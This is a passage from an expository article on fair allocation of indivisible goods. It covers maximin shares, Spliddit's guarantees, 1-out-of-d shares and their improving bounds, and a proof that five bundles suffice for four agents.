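2. Consider all acceptable bundles of q goods whose j-th good has rank (j − 1)k + 1 or later, for every j. Choose the one whose first good comes latest in the order, then whose second good comes latest, and so on.
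3. Give this bundle to any agent who accepts it.

The last agent takes everything that remains.

The two identical agents from the earlier example value nine goods at 13, 13, 13, 13, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 and have shares of 32. The bundles in step 1 add the goods ranked 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 one at a time and are worth 13, 26, 29, 31 and 33, so q is 5. The bundle worth 33 would leave the other agent only 31. Moving only the bundle's last good wouldn't help, since that good is already ranked last.

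Step 2 moves the other goods as well. The first good can have rank 3 but not rank 4, because the bundle needs two goods worth 13. The second good then has rank 4, and the other three can have ranks 7, 8 and 9. This bundle is worth exactly 32, and the four goods left for the other agent are also worth exactly 32 in total.

The rank limits prevent a bundle from taking too many of the best goods. A bundle may still take fewer goods from a high class and more from the lower classes, which could damage several bundles in another agent's partition. But each high-class good it leaves is worth at least as much as all lower-class goods combined, so the other agent can use that good to replace a damaged bundle.

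The rule can fail outside these patterns. If two agents both value six goods at 5, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, each has a share of 7, because the goods can be split into {5, 1, 1} and {3, 3, 1}. The rule gives one agent {5, 3}, which leaves the other agent with goods worth only 6.

### Typical instances and what Spliddit promised

Most instances fit none of these patterns, but Kurokawa and colleagues proved that full shares are still likely to be possible when values are random and there are many agents or goods. Amanatidis and colleagues independently proved this for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and analysed how fast the probability approaches 1.

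These theorems are of little use for small groups, such as a family of four, where the evidence comes mainly from simulations. When goods are relatively few, Kurokawa and colleagues divide each agent's ranking into blocks of (ln n)³ goods and use a matching to give her one good from each block. For 1,000 agents, a block contains about 330 goods. Drawing valuations independently also understates the difficulty of satisfying agents with similar rankings, such as heirs who all want the same house.

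The website Spliddit had attracted more than 45,000 users by June 2015. It guaranteed each user at least two thirds of their maximin share and said it was "extremely likely" that everyone would receive the full share, a claim based on simulations and the results about random values.

When no allocation gives every agent a full share, Spliddit's method of maximizing the smallest fraction of a share that any agent receives could leave many users without their full share. In *Guaranteeing Maximin Shares*, Hosseini and Searns constructed instances for every number of agents n ≥ 4 in which every allocation that maximizes this fraction gives at most three agents their full share, or four if n is odd. They also proved that any two thirds of the agents, chosen in advance, can always get their full shares if the others may receive nothing.

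### A share over more bundles

That last result also gives a guarantee when every agent must receive a share. If we add ten imaginary agents to 20 real ones, any 20 of the 30 can have their full shares, so we can choose the real ones. Their shares are then computed by dividing the goods into 30 bundles instead of 20. In general, an agent's 1-out-of-d share is her maximin share computed with d bundles, where d is larger than n. Increasing d never raises this share, because merging two bundles of a larger partition never lowers the value of its worst bundle.

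A guarantee of this kind doesn't imply any fraction of the ordinary share. If an agent values n goods at 1 each, her ordinary share is 1. With n + 1 bundles, one has to be empty, so her 1-out-of-(n + 1) share is 0.

Giving an agent a fraction of her ordinary share doesn't guarantee her 1-out-of-(n + 1) share either. Suppose one of three agents values four goods at 9 each and a fifth at 7. Her share is 9 whether she divides the goods into three bundles or four. If she receives only the good worth 7, she gets 7/9 of her ordinary share but less than her 1-out-of-4 share.

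Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi (2021), in *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods*, prefer the share over more bundles because small errors in the values affect it less. Suppose one of three agents values four goods at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her ordinary share is 40, and the good worth 30 is exactly 3/4 of it. If the good worth 40 turns out to be worth 40.1, the good worth 30 falls below 3/4 of her ordinary share. It still equals her 1-out-of-4 share, because that share depends only on how she ranks the bundles.

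The smallest d known to work has fallen over time. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi obtained 2n − 2 from the dividing method, and Hosseini and Searns proved ⌈3n/2⌉. Hosseini and colleagues improved this to ⌊3n/2⌋ by restricting how agents may divide the goods. Akrami and colleagues reached 4⌈n/3⌉ with bag filling alone, starting from bags of two goods. For 100 agents, these formulas give 198, 150, 150 and 136 bundles. For seven agents, ⌊3n/2⌋ is still better than 4⌈n/3⌉, with 10 bundles instead of 12.

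Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, proved that n + O(√(n log n)) bundles are enough, so the number of extra bundles need not grow in proportion to n. If each agent divides the goods into d > n bundles and picks one at random, a given good is in n/d < 1 of the chosen bundles on average. For large n, this slack is enough to resolve the conflicts between bundles. With the constants in their theorem, the result improves on 4⌈n/3⌉ only when there are at least about 85,000 agents.

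Feige and Grinberg then lowered d to n + O(log² n) with the rounding method they also used for very large groups. If some agents may receive nothing, the same method gives all but O(log² n) of the agents their full ordinary shares. Ezra and Garbuz show that a lottery can spread the risk of receiving nothing, so that each agent gets at least her proportional share on average and her full ordinary share with probability tending to 1 as n grows.

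An agent's share can also include more than one bundle. She divides the goods into ⌊(ℓ + ½)n⌋ bundles, where n is the number of agents, so that the ℓ worst bundles have the highest possible total value. That value is her share, and Hosseini and colleagues proved that all agents can receive at least their shares at the same time. For ten agents, the share could be the worst bundle out of 15 or the two worst out of 25. If all goods are small, these are worth about 6.7% and 8% of the total, compared with a proportional share of 10%. In simulations with at least about 20 goods per agent, the guarantee for two or more bundles was worth more than the guarantee of 3/4 + 1/(12n) of the ordinary maximin share.

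### Why five bundles are enough for four agents

For four agents, the general results require six bundles. Schwerdtfeger lowered this to five and checked the proof in Lean. Five is the smallest number that works, because four agents can't always all get their ordinary shares, which use four bundles.

The proof uses the dividing method, which needs every waiting agent to be able to divide whatever is left. The plain method can fail with five bundles. Suppose an agent values five goods at 9 each and five at 1 each, so her 1-out-of-5 share is 10. If another agent takes all the small goods, worth only 5 to her, she must make three acceptable bundles from the five goods worth 9 each. At least one of those bundles has at most one good, so it is worth less than 10 to her.

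Schwerdtfeger therefore requires every bundle to contain exactly one of the four best goods, called anchors. The instance is ordered, and an agent's values are normalized so that she has a partition into five bundles worth exactly 1 each. If k one-anchor bundles have gone to others and she valued each at less than 1, she must divide the remaining goods into 4 − k bundles, each containing one anchor and worth at least 1 to her.

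If k is at least 1, she can fill bundles one at a time, adding other goods to an anchor until the bundle is worth 1:

- If k = 3, the remaining goods are worth more than 2 and form the last bundle.
- If k = 2, they are worth more than 3. The first bundle she fills is worth at most 2, because no good is worth more than 1, so more than 1 remains for the other anchor.
- If k = 1, they are worth more than 4. She fills two bundles, and the last goods she adds to them are together worth at most 1. The two bundles are therefore worth at most 3, which again leaves more than 1.

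The limit in the last case comes from the pigeonhole principle. Any two goods that aren't anchors, together with the four anchors, are six goods spread over five bundles, so two of the six must share a bundle worth 1. No pair among the six is worth less than the two that aren't anchors, so those two are worth at most 1 together.

The first division, with k = 0, is the hardest. Let μ be the value of the worst anchor. If μ is at most 1/3, no good added later is worth more than 1/3, so three filled bundles are together worth at most 4 of the total value of 5. If μ is larger, no bundle in her five-bundle partition contains three anchors. When the anchors lie in four different bundles, she merges the fifth bundle with one of those. When only one bundle contains two anchors, two bundles have none. She moves one of the two anchors to one anchor-free bundle and merges the rest of its old bundle with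 the other anchor-free bundle.

In the remaining case, two bundles contain two anchors each, and she has to spread the other three bundles over the four anchors. For example, suppose her partition is {5, 5}, {5, 5} and three copies of {4, 3, 3}, so her share is 10. She splits one {4, 3, 3} between the first two anchors and another between the other two, which gives bundles worth 9, 11, 9 and 11. The third {4, 3, 3} then raises the two low bundles to 13 and 15. In general, each of the two splits leaves a shortfall of at most μ/2. The last bundle can cover both shortfalls because μ is at most 1/2 when a bundle worth 1 contains two anchors.

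With more agents, many bundles may contain two anchors, and this repair no longer covers all the shortfalls.

Budish originally proposed d = n + 1. The course-allocation procedure in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* meets that standard, but it may assign slightly more seats than there are, so it doesn't show that a fixed set of goods can always be allocated this way. For two, three and four agents, some allocation always gives everyone their full 1-out-of-(n + 1) share. For five agents, seven bundles are enough, but nobody knows whether six are.
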